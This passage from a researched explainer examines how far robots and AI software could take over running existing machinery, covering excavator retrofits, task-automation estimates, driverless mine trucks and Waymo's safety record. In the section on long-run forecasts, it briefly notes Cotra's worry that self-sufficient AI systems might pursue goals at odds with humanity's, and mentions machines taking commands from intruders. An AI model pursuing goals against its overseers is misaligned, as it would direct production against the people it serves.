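# How far robots could take over the operation of existing machinery and infrastructure

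## What would it mean for robots to run the machinery we already have?

Automating existing machinery means having robots or software run it. This machinery includes vehicles, mines, factory lines, power plants and water networks, and engineers designed nearly all of it for human workers. An excavator has a seat, a windscreen and levers within arm's reach, and a power station has a control room with screens and alarms. An owner who wants to replace the worker can use a robot or software that works with the equipment as it is, modify the equipment, or buy new machines. But a country's capital stock (the buildings, machines and infrastructure in place at a given time) is replaced slowly, so for some decades the amount of work robots can take over will depend heavily on how well they can run equipment that wasn't designed for them.

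Some long-run forecasts go much further and have machines running all physical production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from AGI, meaning an AI that can do nearly all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also run robots, and that robots and automated factories would then build more of themselves in a period of very fast physical growth. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from the research institute Forethought, had sketched the same idea. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with the industry that supports them, could survive and multiply without any human work. Cotra thinks it could come soon, and Lee doubts it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, an earlier sceptic,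 once attacked a forecast that robots would take over nearly all grounds-maintenance jobs, at a time when he could find no robot doing that work.

### The jobs around an excavator

An excavator is a digging machine with a rotating cab, a jointed arm and a bucket. Its operator, a person or a system, watches the machine and gives it commands. According to a New Atlas report on a new controller from MIT, an operator using standard joysticks has to translate every flick of the wrist into rotation of the cab, extension of the arm or movement of the bucket. People usually need years before this becomes natural.

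Moving the levers is only one part of running a machine. O*NET's *Operating Engineers and Other Construction Equipment Operators*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, also includes deciding what to do by talking to clients, studying plans and finding buried pipes and wires before digging. While operating the machine, someone has to line it up with reference stakes and follow hand signals from the crew. Someone also has to take care of its fuel, hydraulic hoses and attachments, and truck it to the next site. A related O*NET list, for work with digging machines, adds inspecting the machine before starting it, lubricating it, and replacing gears, bearings and bucket teeth.

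O*NET rates the importance of tasks on a scale that runs to 100. Working the levers and pedals scores 90, locating underground services 87, and repairing and maintaining equipment 85. The scores measure importance rather than hours, and on a large site a surveyor, a fuel driver and a mechanic may share the tasks with the person in the cab. Even so, a machine that digs well by itself has taken over only one part of the work, and people still do the deciding, tending, inspecting and repairing.

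### Four ways to replace the person at the controls

The most literal approach is to put a robot in the operator's seat. A general-purpose robot is one meant for many tasks, and a humanoid is a general-purpose robot with a roughly human shape. In *Success in Having a Humanoid Robot Drive an Industrial Vehicle Outdoors* (2003), the Japanese research institute AIST and two companies reported that their humanoid, HRP-1S, had driven an ordinary backhoe from its seat and dug with it, in the rain and wearing protective clothing. They saw two advantages over automating the backhoe itself. A humanoid could climb down to check the site or make simple repairs, and it could operate any industrial vehicle without the vehicle being modified.

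Both advantages were prospects more than results. A person controlled the robot from a distance (teleoperation), and the team still had to develop a wireless link and a robot that could board the vehicle unaided. Humanoids doing construction work are still commonly teleoperated. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), one person controlled a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, using an extended-reality system for the arms and pedals for walking. The robot carried tools and painted a surface, neither of which involved sitting at another machine's controls. It succeeded in every carrying trial and 80 per cent of painting trials, but took substantially longer than a person working by hand.

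A cheaper way to work the same levers is to fit motors to them. ASME's *Kit Turns Humble Machine into Smooth Excavator* describes a kit from the research institute SRI that pushes and pulls an excavator's existing knobs, levers and pedals. Engineers adapt it to a different model by laser-scanning the cab and working out where the motors should go, which takes a few months. The kit cannot leave the cab to inspect a burst hose, and a person still has to drive the excavator with joysticks or a virtual-reality headset, which the team tested from about 20 miles away.

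A retrofit changes the machine itself, adding sensors, computing and control links so that it can run without a person at its controls. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, fits excavators with a rack on the cab roof. According to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*, the system combines laser scanning, satellite positioning, motion sensors and eight cameras with a computer inside the cab. The Swiss firm Gravis Robotics sells a rival rooftop kit. In Equipment World's *Watch Develon’s New 27-Ton Excavator Run Autonomously With Gravis Robotics Kit* (2026), a person enters a few instructions on a tablet and the excavator then digs with no one in the cab or steering it remotely.

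Bedrock Robotics advertises a same-day retrofit that makes no permanent changes to the machine. So far, though, the machines it runs without an operator are new ones that it fitted and tested at its own headquarters, according to *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, expected to be working on partners' equipment by the end of 2026. He also said that existing machines pose a difficulty because the system depends on the excavator's own sensors and on signals about its mechanical health. An older machine that provides less of this data would presumably be harder to convert.

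Software can also take over without a new robot body where an industrial control system is already in place. Such a system consists of the sensors, controllers and software that run a plant or network and show its state to staff. People in a waterworks control room usually adjust a valve by changing a number on a screen, and a controller moves the valve. An AI with permission to change that number can do the same job without arms or eyes. This approach is of little use for a lone excavator, because most of its commands come from the person in the seat. A fleet of self-driving machines is more like a plant because it has a supervisor system, which ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), an international safety standard, describes as the fleet's "command and control centre". Software acting through that system could assign work to every machine on the site, but it could not repair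 them.

Finally, an owner can buy a machine designed with no place for a driver. The Chinese company EACON (2026) announced in August that its driving software was running such a truck at a mine in northern China. The truck carries 136 tonnes and has no cab and no fixed front or rear, so it can approach a loading point in one direction and leave in the other without a U-turn. Cabless excavators are less advanced. Equipment World's *Yanmar Unveils Prototype Electric Excavator* describes a small prototype for disaster sites and other difficult places.

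Sources disagree about which of these routes matters most. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoids, because most equipment suits human workers, and expects large efficiency gains later from dropping that constraint. Binder thinks the human form matters less, because programming agents do not type on keyboards and a tool bolted straight to a robotic arm needs no fingers to grip it. In his exchange with Cotra, Lee argues that for most tasks a simpler robot already does 90 per cent of the work more cheaply and durably than a humanoid, provided that a person sets the box of parts beside it.

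A capable humanoid could in principle do every job around an existing excavator without modifying it, but it is the least proven option. A retrofit can already automate digging, but little else. A cabless machine may be the most efficient, but buying one means retiring an old machine rather than automating it.

### When software directs and people do the handling

In a halfway case, which Forethought calls "AI-directed human labour", people would still do the physical work but an AI would do the thinking. Workers would carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and the AI would follow what they did and give each of them specific advice in real time. It could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory worked, or coordinate many people on a complicated project and revise the plan as they went. On a building site, it might tell a novice where to place the next bucketful,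 or a labourer with no mechanic's training which hose to replace.

When people teleoperated HRP-1S, they supplied the judgement and the robot supplied the arms. AI-directed labour reverses these roles, with software supplying the judgement and people doing the physical work, so it does not depend on better robots. Forethought therefore expects this stage before fully automated factories, but acknowledges that regulation and people's willingness to adapt would set its pace. The note, which is labelled rough, is an argument about a possible future, not a survey of what employers do now.

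Cotra and Lee consider an extreme version of this idea, in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee accepts that this could work in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he doubts that the workers would put up with it. Instructions also can't replace physical skill, which is part of what an excavator operator spends years learning. AI direction should therefore help most when the hard part is knowing what to do, as in diagnosing a fault, and least when the hard part is the movement itself.

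### Why an empty cab still has people behind it

Machines that run themselves differ in how much human attention they need. In assisted operation, a person drives and software helps with part of the task. Under the ISO standard's definition, the operator keeps overall control and sole responsibility, while a feature such as automatic digging has limited authority over a single control. SAE's *Komatsu augments intelligent machine control in new excavator* (2025) describes a Komatsu excavator of this kind, with factory-fitted 3D boundary control and a roomier cab for the operator.

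In supervised operation, the machine does the work while a person watches, ready to take over. Bedrock spent a year at this stage. On a factory site in Phoenix, its excavators moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and, according to Equipment World, loaded it into human-driven dump trucks. In unattended operation, no person is at the machine, though someone may be watching or on call. Bedrock announced its first unattended work in August 2026, on sites in Texas and Nevada. A few months earlier, HD Hyundai Site Solution had announced a driverless 22-ton excavator on a Swiss construction project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Unmanned Excavator Deployed for the First Time* (2026). Both accounts are based on the companies' own announcements.

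ISO classifies machines differently, by how much of the work they do alone. An autonomous machine needs no operator control during its normal operating cycle, while a semi-autonomous one needs a person to complete some of its tasks. The same machine can rank differently on the two scales. An excavator might dig all night with nobody near it and still count as semi-autonomous, because a person has to drive it to the next trench.

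Under the 2017 standard, even a fully autonomous machine has an operator, defined as a person with control of the machine and responsibility for it. The standard requires a way to stop the machine from a safe distance, and after such a stop the machine may not move again until an operator acts. A second edition, ISO (2019), has replaced the 2017 standard and remains current.

By Bedrock's own account, its excavators still need people at several points, even with no one in the cab. A site manager sets the initial plan. The excavator works only in conditions that someone has approved, Bedrock's chief executive told Construction Dive, and it stops if it detects a fault or if a person comes too close. It requests help when it stops making progress, and Peterson told Oitzman that the company has a process for dealing with that. People also have to refuel the machine, grease it and change its bucket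 teeth, since the sensors mounted on its roof can't do this work.

A missing cab doesn't show that a machine drives itself. The compact loader in Heavy Equipment Guide's *CASE debuts electric compact wheel loader concept* has no cab because its driver sits in a separate control lounge. To judge a claim that a machine runs with no one aboard, readers need to know how often a person must intervene (help, correct or restart the machine), how many machines one person watches, and who does the rest of the work around them.

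### What the long-run forecasts take for granted

A forecast that machines will run all of production is right only if the machines can do the work, their owners adopt them, and someone or something directs them reliably. A robotic excavator that cannot cope with wet clay will not replace a human operator, however cheap it is. If it can do the work but costs more than a crew, contractors will not buy it. Even if it works well and sells well, a site manager will switch it off as a hazard if it digs in the wrong place or takes commands from an intruder.

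The forecast can therefore be no more probable than its least probable assumption, however the assumptions are related. If each of the three had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all three holding would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. They are not independent, since a machine that often needs help finds few buyers, and one that sells widely gives its makers more experience to learn from. An introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, makes a related criticism: Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little idea of how likely it is.

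Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also run machinery if someone gave it motors and grippers, because it would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which he takes as proof that the hardware is good enough once the control is. He grants that current AI is not close to AGI. Cotra also leans towards seeing AI, rather than hardware, as the bottleneck. Lee thinks the hardware falls short too, in touch and fine handling and, above all, in durability and the cost of repair.

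Teleoperation partly tests whether robots are slow because they lack intelligence, since a person controls the robot. If Ali Pour and colleagues found the work slow even with a person in control, a lack of intelligence cannot be the whole explanation. But the delay may come from the robot itself or from the operator's headset and pedals, which an AI would not need.

Adoption can fail even when the technology works. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives the example of Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. He saw them on a university campus, thought they worked well and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. He is unsure why, and suspects some mix of maintenance work, reliability and thin margins. Binder answers that slow uptake would delay an industrial explosion but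 not stop it, and that a ban in one place would move the building elsewhere, because some country would always accept the profits. This is a fair defence of the claim that full automation will come eventually, but a much weaker defence of a forecast with a date, which a fifteen-year delay would make wrong.

Binder and Cotra have different concerns about control. Binder mostly describes machines that serve their owners, and he fears governments that no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. Cotra discusses self-sufficient AI partly because AI systems might pursue goals at odds with humanity's. Output will not grow as predicted if machines keep halting or work at cross purposes. If they work reliably but serve the wrong interests, output may grow as fast as predicted, and the forecast will be wrong only about who benefits.

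## How much of the work needs a body, and how much needs hands?

Production needs a robot body only where something has to be moved, handled or inspected on site. If most of the work in a factory or on a building site were planning and paperwork, software alone could take over much of it, and the clumsiness of today's robots would matter less. Binder tried to measure the split in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the 2026 series of posts that sets out his forecast. He finds that more than half of the tasks need no body and about a third need hands or a mechanical substitute.

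### From industries to activities

Binder's calculation starts with US input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. He uses them to work out the make-up of an economy that puts all its output into its own growth, keeping today's production methods but replacing the workers with robots and computer chips. Construction then rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of the economy and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, while most services and consumer goods almost disappear. Binder therefore argues that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect how fast such an economy can grow.

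He uses the same data to derive the occupations this economy would need, which he calls the core. Most are heavy-industry trades. He then splits each occupation into what O*NET, which describes work at several levels of detail, calls "detailed work activities". Singulariki, a site that republishes O*NET data, lists one such activity, *Operate industrial equipment*. Eleven occupations share it, and it covers 14 narrower tasks, each specific to one occupation. Binder weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts it into one of five categories by what it would take to automate it.

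| Category | Share of the core's tasks | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, or remote work (two categories) | Over half | Nothing, or an AI without a body |
| Operating machines | 6% | Sensors on the machine, and an AI that sends the control signals |
| Perception | 8% | Fixed instruments, or a drone or walking robot that carries them |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Robot arms, mobile robots and other bodies |

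The remote tasks are mostly the data collection, paperwork and coordination that keep a plant running, and Binder doesn't consider them demanding. Operating the excavators, cranes and trucks that companies are now fitting with driving software falls mainly into the 6 per cent. By this count, even fully automating these machines would remove only a small part of the core's labour.

To see which kinds of job make up the manual third, Binder multiplies the number of workers in each occupation by the fraction of its tasks that are manual. Factory jobs account for about half of the total, field jobs (outdoors, in uncontrolled surroundings) for 32 per cent, and maintenance and repair jobs for 18 per cent. As shares of all the core's tasks, these come to roughly 16, 11 and 6 per cent. Binder expects factory work to be the easiest to automate, because engineers can design variation out of a factory,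 and maintenance to be among the hardest, because breakdowns aren't routine. He calls the classes approximate, because factory workers also mend machines and much maintenance work is ordinary servicing.

### A machinist's week

A machinist, who cuts metal parts on lathes and milling machines, does some work in every category. The sorting below is an illustration, not Binder's own. Several of the activities come from the O*NET list in Singulariki's *What work is made of*.

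Machinists attend training sessions, which would be unnecessary if an AI could copy what it had learned to every other machine. They also keep operational records and plan the order of cuts, which are remote work. Moving a heavy casting into place with a hoist is machine operation. Measuring the finished part against its specification is perception, although someone still has to bring the part to the gauge. Clamping the raw metal, changing a worn cutter and clearing away the shavings are manual. Adjusting equipment so that it performs well, a common O*NET activity, is remote work if it means changing a number on the machine's controller, but manual if it means tightening a loose clamp.

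Work that needs no body can still be hard. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025) reported that AI models at the time could not produce a physically sound plan for machining one simple part. Models have improved a great deal since, and Binder assumes AGI. But the share of tasks in his remote category indicates what equipment an AI would need, and very little about whether a given AI could do those tasks.

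The machinist example also shows that the manual share of a job can depend heavily on how its activities are weighted. Suppose the job had six activities: training, record-keeping, planning, hoisting, measuring, and loading the machine. Three need no body, and only loading, or 17 per cent of the list, is manual. If loading takes up 20 hours of a 40-hour week, however, half of the machinist's time is manual, three times the share found by counting activities. Binder describes weighting activities by the number of people who do them, with no mention of hours, so an annual training session could count for as much as a daily shift of lifting. O*NET collects data from workers on how often they perform each task, which would allow a rough correction.

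### Who drew the lines?

Binder calls the five categories "our classifications" and reports no outside raters and no test of whether a second person would sort the activities the same way. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thanks Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, for help with all aspects of the project, so a model may have done some of the sorting. An older study by Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, surveyed more than 150 specialists and collected over 4,500 ratings of how automatable particular tasks were. Experts can share the same mistake, but the spread of their answers gives some idea of the margin of error, which Binder does not provide for his percentages.

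A claim such as "a third of tasks need hands" calls for caution if a language model did much of the sorting, because it depends on how high the model's scores are, not just on their order. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) had a language model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, relate to 52 human abilities, such as finger dexterity. They collected 20 ratings for every pair and checked them against a survey of people. They advise readers to treat their results as a ranking, because the model could reproduce the human ordering while scoring too high or too low overall.

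The manual share also depends on how manual work is defined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *gross and fine manipulation*, a guide to one part of a US survey of job requirements, counts a truck driver's use of the steering wheel and gear shift as work with the hands. On that definition, Binder's 6 per cent for operating machines would be added to the manual third, bringing it to 39 per cent. The guide also counts a graphic designer's use of a mouse, so much of the remote work would become manual too. Binder's boundary makes more sense for his purpose, since an AI that can send signals directly to a vehicle doesn't need to hold the steering wheel. But the vehicle must already accept electronic commands or be retrofitted to do so, and a humanoid in the driver's seat would still have to steer by hand.

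### What gets lost when a job becomes a list

A single work activity can include very different actions. Gao and Huang (2026) used a group of language models to break 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 smaller actions, about eight per activity. When they grouped these actions by meaning and compared them with existing measures of exposure to AI, physical work with tools was at one extreme and planning and design at the other, with a broad range in between. Inspecting a machine, for example, may include reading a manual, removing a panel and deciding what the wear means, so putting the whole activity into any one of Binder's categories will misclassify some of those actions.

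Task lists also leave out the connections between tasks. Collab365's *industrial machinery mechanics*, which draws on O*NET, divides a mechanic's job into 16 tasks, including studying manuals and replacing broken components. An AI could read the manual, but mechanics often learn what is wrong by taking the machine apart, and what they find determines which part of the manual they need next. An AI could direct this work remotely only if a person or robot on site kept showing it what was there. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their index, which treats robot capabilities as separable and so can't represent a task that needs several at once.

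The remaining tasks in a job can also determine whether automating the main one is worthwhile. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on a study by Anthropic, uses welding as an example. A robot with cameras and AI can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. Automating those tasks too would bring the cost to about five times that of a person, so the employer would still hire a welder even though a tally would correctly mark welding as automatable.

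Binder can class reading an instrument as perception, or logging its output as remote work, because he assumes that the information reaches the AI. That is harder to arrange with old equipment. A new plant can have sensors built in, but in a workshop full of forty-year-old lathes, someone has to install cameras and data links first or keep collecting the readings in person.

Even a perfect list of what machines can do would be a poor predictor of who uses them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US workers about generative AI, which needs no robot and very little installation. Scores for a job's or task's exposure to AI explained some of the variation in use, but far from all of it. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it, so people doing very similar work made different choices.

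### Adding back the shops, hospitals and houses

Binder leaves out most services because he is asking how fast industry could copy itself. An estimate of how much of today's work robots could do has to include them. Sartor and colleagues matched robot exposure with AI exposure for occupations that employ about 125 million US workers. About 49 million of them (39 per cent) work in office support, sales, management, or business and finance, while about 20 million (16 per cent) work in production, construction, mining, installation and repair. These totals are rough because the matching drops some occupations, but this mix of jobs is very different from the one in Binder's core.

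Adding the offices would raise the share of work that needs no body. Adding the roughly 27 million people in health care, food service, cleaning, grounds maintenance and personal care would lower it, because much of their work involves handling food, furniture or other people. Adding housing would also make the manual work more varied. Binder expects industrial builders to repeat a few standard designs on flat, convenient sites, and he grants that houses and offices are harder to standardise. His five categories also have no obvious place for work such as reassuring a frightened patient, where a nurse's presence may be part of the service.

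For the whole economy, the best available comparison is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), which assesses today's autonomous robots. It covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations and, unlike Binder's count, weights them by working time as well as employment. It finds that physical tasks take up 46 per cent of all US working hours, and that robots can do 74 per cent of that physical work under at least some conditions. Multiplying these shares gives 34 per cent of all hours. Physical work that today's robots can't do even in favourable settings takes up another 12 per cent of hours and includes much of nursing and general repair.

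Machine operation, perception and manual work make up 47 per cent of the tasks in Binder's core, close to Anthropic's figure for physical work, which is 46 per cent of hours in the whole economy. The similarity is surprising, because a core of foundries and building sites should be far more physical than an economy in which about two in five workers have office, sales or management jobs. This may be partly because the definitions differ and the core also employs engineers and clerks. But Binder counts activities instead of hours, which would also produce this result by giving paperwork too much weight. The share of the core's working time that needs a body is therefore probably higher than 47 per cent, perhaps much higher.

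Sartor and colleagues also reproduce an evaluation that supports the same conclusion, in which experienced workers judged language models' work on O*NET tasks. Models completed an acceptable version of 12 per cent of all tasks in construction and extraction, compared with 52 per cent in computing and mathematics. Most of the gap arose because fewer construction and extraction tasks suited a language model in the first place. The acceptance rates imply that only about a fifth of construction and extraction tasks offered a time saving of even 10 per cent. Binder's figure should be higher, because his core includes factories and engineering offices and he also counts tasks that would vanish, but a fifth is still far below his estimate of over half.

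The two studies also disagree about how much physical work robots cannot do. Binder guesses that if AGI had to automate everything with today's machines, it would fail at a few per cent of tasks. Anthropic's equivalent figure is about a quarter of physical work. Much of the difference arises because Binder accepts teleoperated work as proof of what a robot can physically do, whereas Anthropic counts only machines that sense and act for themselves. Which figure is the better guide to a world with AGI depends on whether software or hardware is the main limit on robots today.

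Anthropic estimates that in each year of the past half-century, robots became able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, halving the remaining quarter would take about 34 years. AGI might break the trend, but the more immediate problem for existing workplaces is that most of the work robots can already do is feasible only in limited settings. Some tasks are feasible only on a production line that engineers laid out for robots, others in an orderly warehouse, and relatively few somewhere as unpredictable as a public road. The 34 per cent figure is therefore too high for a factory or building site not designed for robots.

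## How far do vehicles and heavy machines already work without an operator?

Companies already run thousands of mine trucks and taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and in August 2026 some excavators began working on building sites with nobody in the cab. These machines are the best evidence so far of how well robots work outside production lines designed for them. Nearly all of them operate in restricted settings, and all rely on people somewhere. The excavator is a useful example of what converting a machine involves, because its arm, its tracks and the ground under it all move.

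### Converting an excavator, step by step

Retrofitting an excavator to work without an operator starts with tracking the position of its arm. A person in the cab can see where the bucket is, but a computer has to calculate it from the angle of each joint, which many excavators don't measure. According to *Joint-State Inference for Autonomous Excavators Using Cab-View Vision-Control Fusion* (2026), engineers usually add motion sensors, tilt sensors, or gauges that measure how far each hydraulic cylinder has extended, all of which have to be calibrated and maintained. The paper's method is meant to avoid this work by inferring the angles from a camera's view out of the cab. An error of one degree at the base of a nine-metre arm moves the bucket by about 16 centimetres, enough to hit a pipe that the plan had avoided.

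The computer also needs the position of the whole machine. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, so automated machines commonly use a more precise form, in which a fixed station nearby sends corrections that reduce the error to a few centimetres. *Machine Learning-Based Self-Localization Using Internal Sensors for Automating Bulldozers* (2025) points out that automated bulldozers relying on this signal cannot operate when they lose it, which can happen under bridges, beside buildings and during some solar flares. The paper estimates the bulldozer's movement from its tracks, engine and hydraulics instead. A Japanese project, *Automatic Operation of an Articulated Dump Truck* (2025), dealt with sites in mines and mountains, where there may be no fixed station or mobile network. The team fitted four satellite receivers to an existing truck and took the corrections from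 satellites. They retrofitted a truck because new automated ones cost too much for many smaller contractors.

Next, the software has to decide where to dig. In *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026), a laser scanner on a scaled-down excavator produced a height map and a three-dimensional grid of five-centimetre cells. One computer interpreted the scene and planned the next scoop, a second ran the learned digging movements, and a third drove the actuators. The process has to repeat after every scoop because each one reshapes the ground. The physical experiments used one type of soil and the excavator stayed in one spot, so they provide little evidence about whether the system could drive to the next trench or dig wet clay.

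How the computer moves the arm depends on the age of the machine. On recent models, the joysticks may already send electrical signals. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) intercepted those signals on a five-tonne John Deere loader and replaced them with commands from an ordinary laptop. The project read the factory-fitted wheel sensors through the machine's data network and added only two motion sensors. On many older machines, the joystick instead opens a small "pilot" valve, and oil pressure from that valve moves the larger valve that drives the arm. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) therefore had to fit electrically driven pilot valves to a 12-ton excavator before a computer could control it.

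Hydraulics respond unevenly, so the controller has to keep correcting itself. A common method is:

command = predicted command + gain × (wanted speed − measured speed)

If the plan calls for the arm to rise at 10 degrees a second and it is rising at only 8, the controller adds a correction proportional to the difference. A higher gain corrects errors faster, but too high a gain will make the arm overshoot and shake.

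Cameras and laser scanners must also detect people early enough for the machine to stop. When an excavator turns six times a minute, a bucket nine metres from its centre moves at about 5.7 metres a second. If the software takes half a second to recognise a person, the bucket travels nearly three metres before braking begins. According to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), Bedrock says its excavators work without barriers around them and, after stopping for a person, stay still until the area is clear. This pause differs from the ISO standard's emergency stop, which an operator has to end.

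Stopping is easier for an excavator than for most vehicles. It can usually lower its bucket and wait, which loses some time and may leave trucks queuing. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft can't stop until it has landed.

### Bedrock's excavators at work

Bedrock's first jobs with empty cabs are all large earthworks. Oitzman lists a water treatment plant in Nevada with the contractor Sundt, a site of several million cubic yards in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a project of 1.2 million cubic yards with Zachry Construction. Peterson described the work as clearing earth, cutting and filling, and rough digging before foundations. Work that needs more finesse was still in development. Haydon, a newer customer with a remote site in Texas, plans to test the system on trenches, where the bucket has to follow a set line and depth.

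The few figures on the scale of this work come from people with a stake in it. Neither Oitzman nor Move the Needle reports how many machines run with empty cabs, how many hours they have worked or how often someone had to help. *Breaking Ground with Bedrock*, by the investor Eclipse, reports "dozens of machines" fitted with the system on active sites, but that figure predates the empty-cab work and includes supervised machines. Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, aims to have at least 100 autonomous machines in commercial operation by 2027, according to an article from The Robot Report relayed by O’Shei (2026) in *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware*. Bedrock also says that it has more than doubled its customer base since 2025, but a new customer may start with a single machine.

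In the earlier supervised test in Phoenix, Bedrock's excavators moved 65,000 cubic yards. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators* reports that Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards on that site, so Bedrock's share was about 9 per cent. Dan Green, Sundt's project manager, put the Bedrock excavators at about 10 per cent of the site's utilisation. The machines did the most repetitive part of the job, which Eric Cylwik, Sundt's director of innovation, described in ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* as "a very similar task 12 hours a day, seven days a week".

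People still plan the dig, service the excavator, deal with it when it gets stuck, and organise site access and the movement of other vehicles. Experienced operators also helped train the system, which Green said drew on the different techniques of several operators. Retrofitting creates some new work too. Dina (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that part of the company's latest funding will pay for field teams to keep the machines running.

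### Mine trucks are years ahead

Driverless haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock around mines, are far more common than driverless excavators. According to GlobalData figures published by Mining Technology, China had 2,090 driverless haul trucks in July 2025, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Australia had 1,024, Canada 344 and Chile 208.

Suppliers gave higher totals in 2026. Skillings (2026) reports that EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 autonomous trucks, and its Chinese competitor CiDi claims about 1,900 at nearly 40 mines. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu commissioned its thousandth very large autonomous truck in April, according to Pitts (2026), and its fleet has moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material. The sum of these totals is not a reliable count of working trucks. As Pitts notes in a separate article, CiDi's figures are cumulative shipments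 that no outsider has audited, and some of the trucks may be out of service or not yet in use.

Mines have successfully used converted driverless trucks as well as new ones. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan has converted a fleet of 33 at its Bagdad mine in Arizona. Krishnan (2026) reports that EACON runs autonomous night shifts with retrofitted Komatsu trucks at the Havana Pit in Western Australia.

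Hauling is also simpler than digging. A haul truck travels between known loading and dumping points on a private road, which it does not reshape as it goes. The mining company controls who may enter and can require every other vehicle in the area to carry a positioning unit, so that the control system can track it. An excavator on a building site has to deal with changing ground and with water trucks that drive up while it is digging.

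### Waymo on public roads

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis on public roads, where it cannot control who else drives. In February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). By November the company was reporting more than half a million rides a week. Many of its cars are production Jaguars to which it adds sensors and computers, so they are also conversions, but of new vehicles. The cars do all the driving, but only in areas and conditions that Waymo has approved.

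Waymo has compared its cars with comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company puts the difference at 841 injury crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). The 82 per cent and 841 figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, and that human drivers would have been in about 1,025 over the same distance.

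Outside researchers found a similar advantage in older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police were 68 per cent less frequent than among human drivers in the same places, and injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

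Waymo supplied the mileage for the IIHS study, so the study is not wholly independent, and the researchers had to judge which incidents a human driver would have reported. The study is also based on only 64 driverless crashes. By a rough calculation that allows for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60 to 76 per cent, but chance could not plausibly explain the whole difference.

More seriously, an average over past miles may not apply to new roads or new software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so older miles may come from a different product. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026. Most of the 270 million miles therefore probably came from ordinary streets, so the safety record is much weaker evidence about freeways.

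On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's freeway operations, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued its service on ordinary streets.

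The incidents in May had been similar, and Waymo had made corrections before gradually resuming the rides in late July. The cars had an excellent crash record overall but repeatedly failed to recognise that people had temporarily changed the rules of the road. Because all the cars run much the same software, one weakness can take a whole service off the road at once, whereas a human driver who ignores a row of cones does not stop other drivers from working.

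Driverless lorries have a shorter record. The US company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, using new lorries fitted with its own sensors and computers. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the request of PACCAR, which makes the lorries. Aurora also has a remote assistance team, which it described in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026).

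### Railways, ports, farms, ships and aircraft

Other industries have tried approaches ranging from converting old machines to designing new ones for automation. The examples below are well-established projects, listed with their start dates.

| Example | Converted or built for autonomy | Setting | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto's ore trains, Australia (2018) | Converted locomotives | The company's own railway | Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away |
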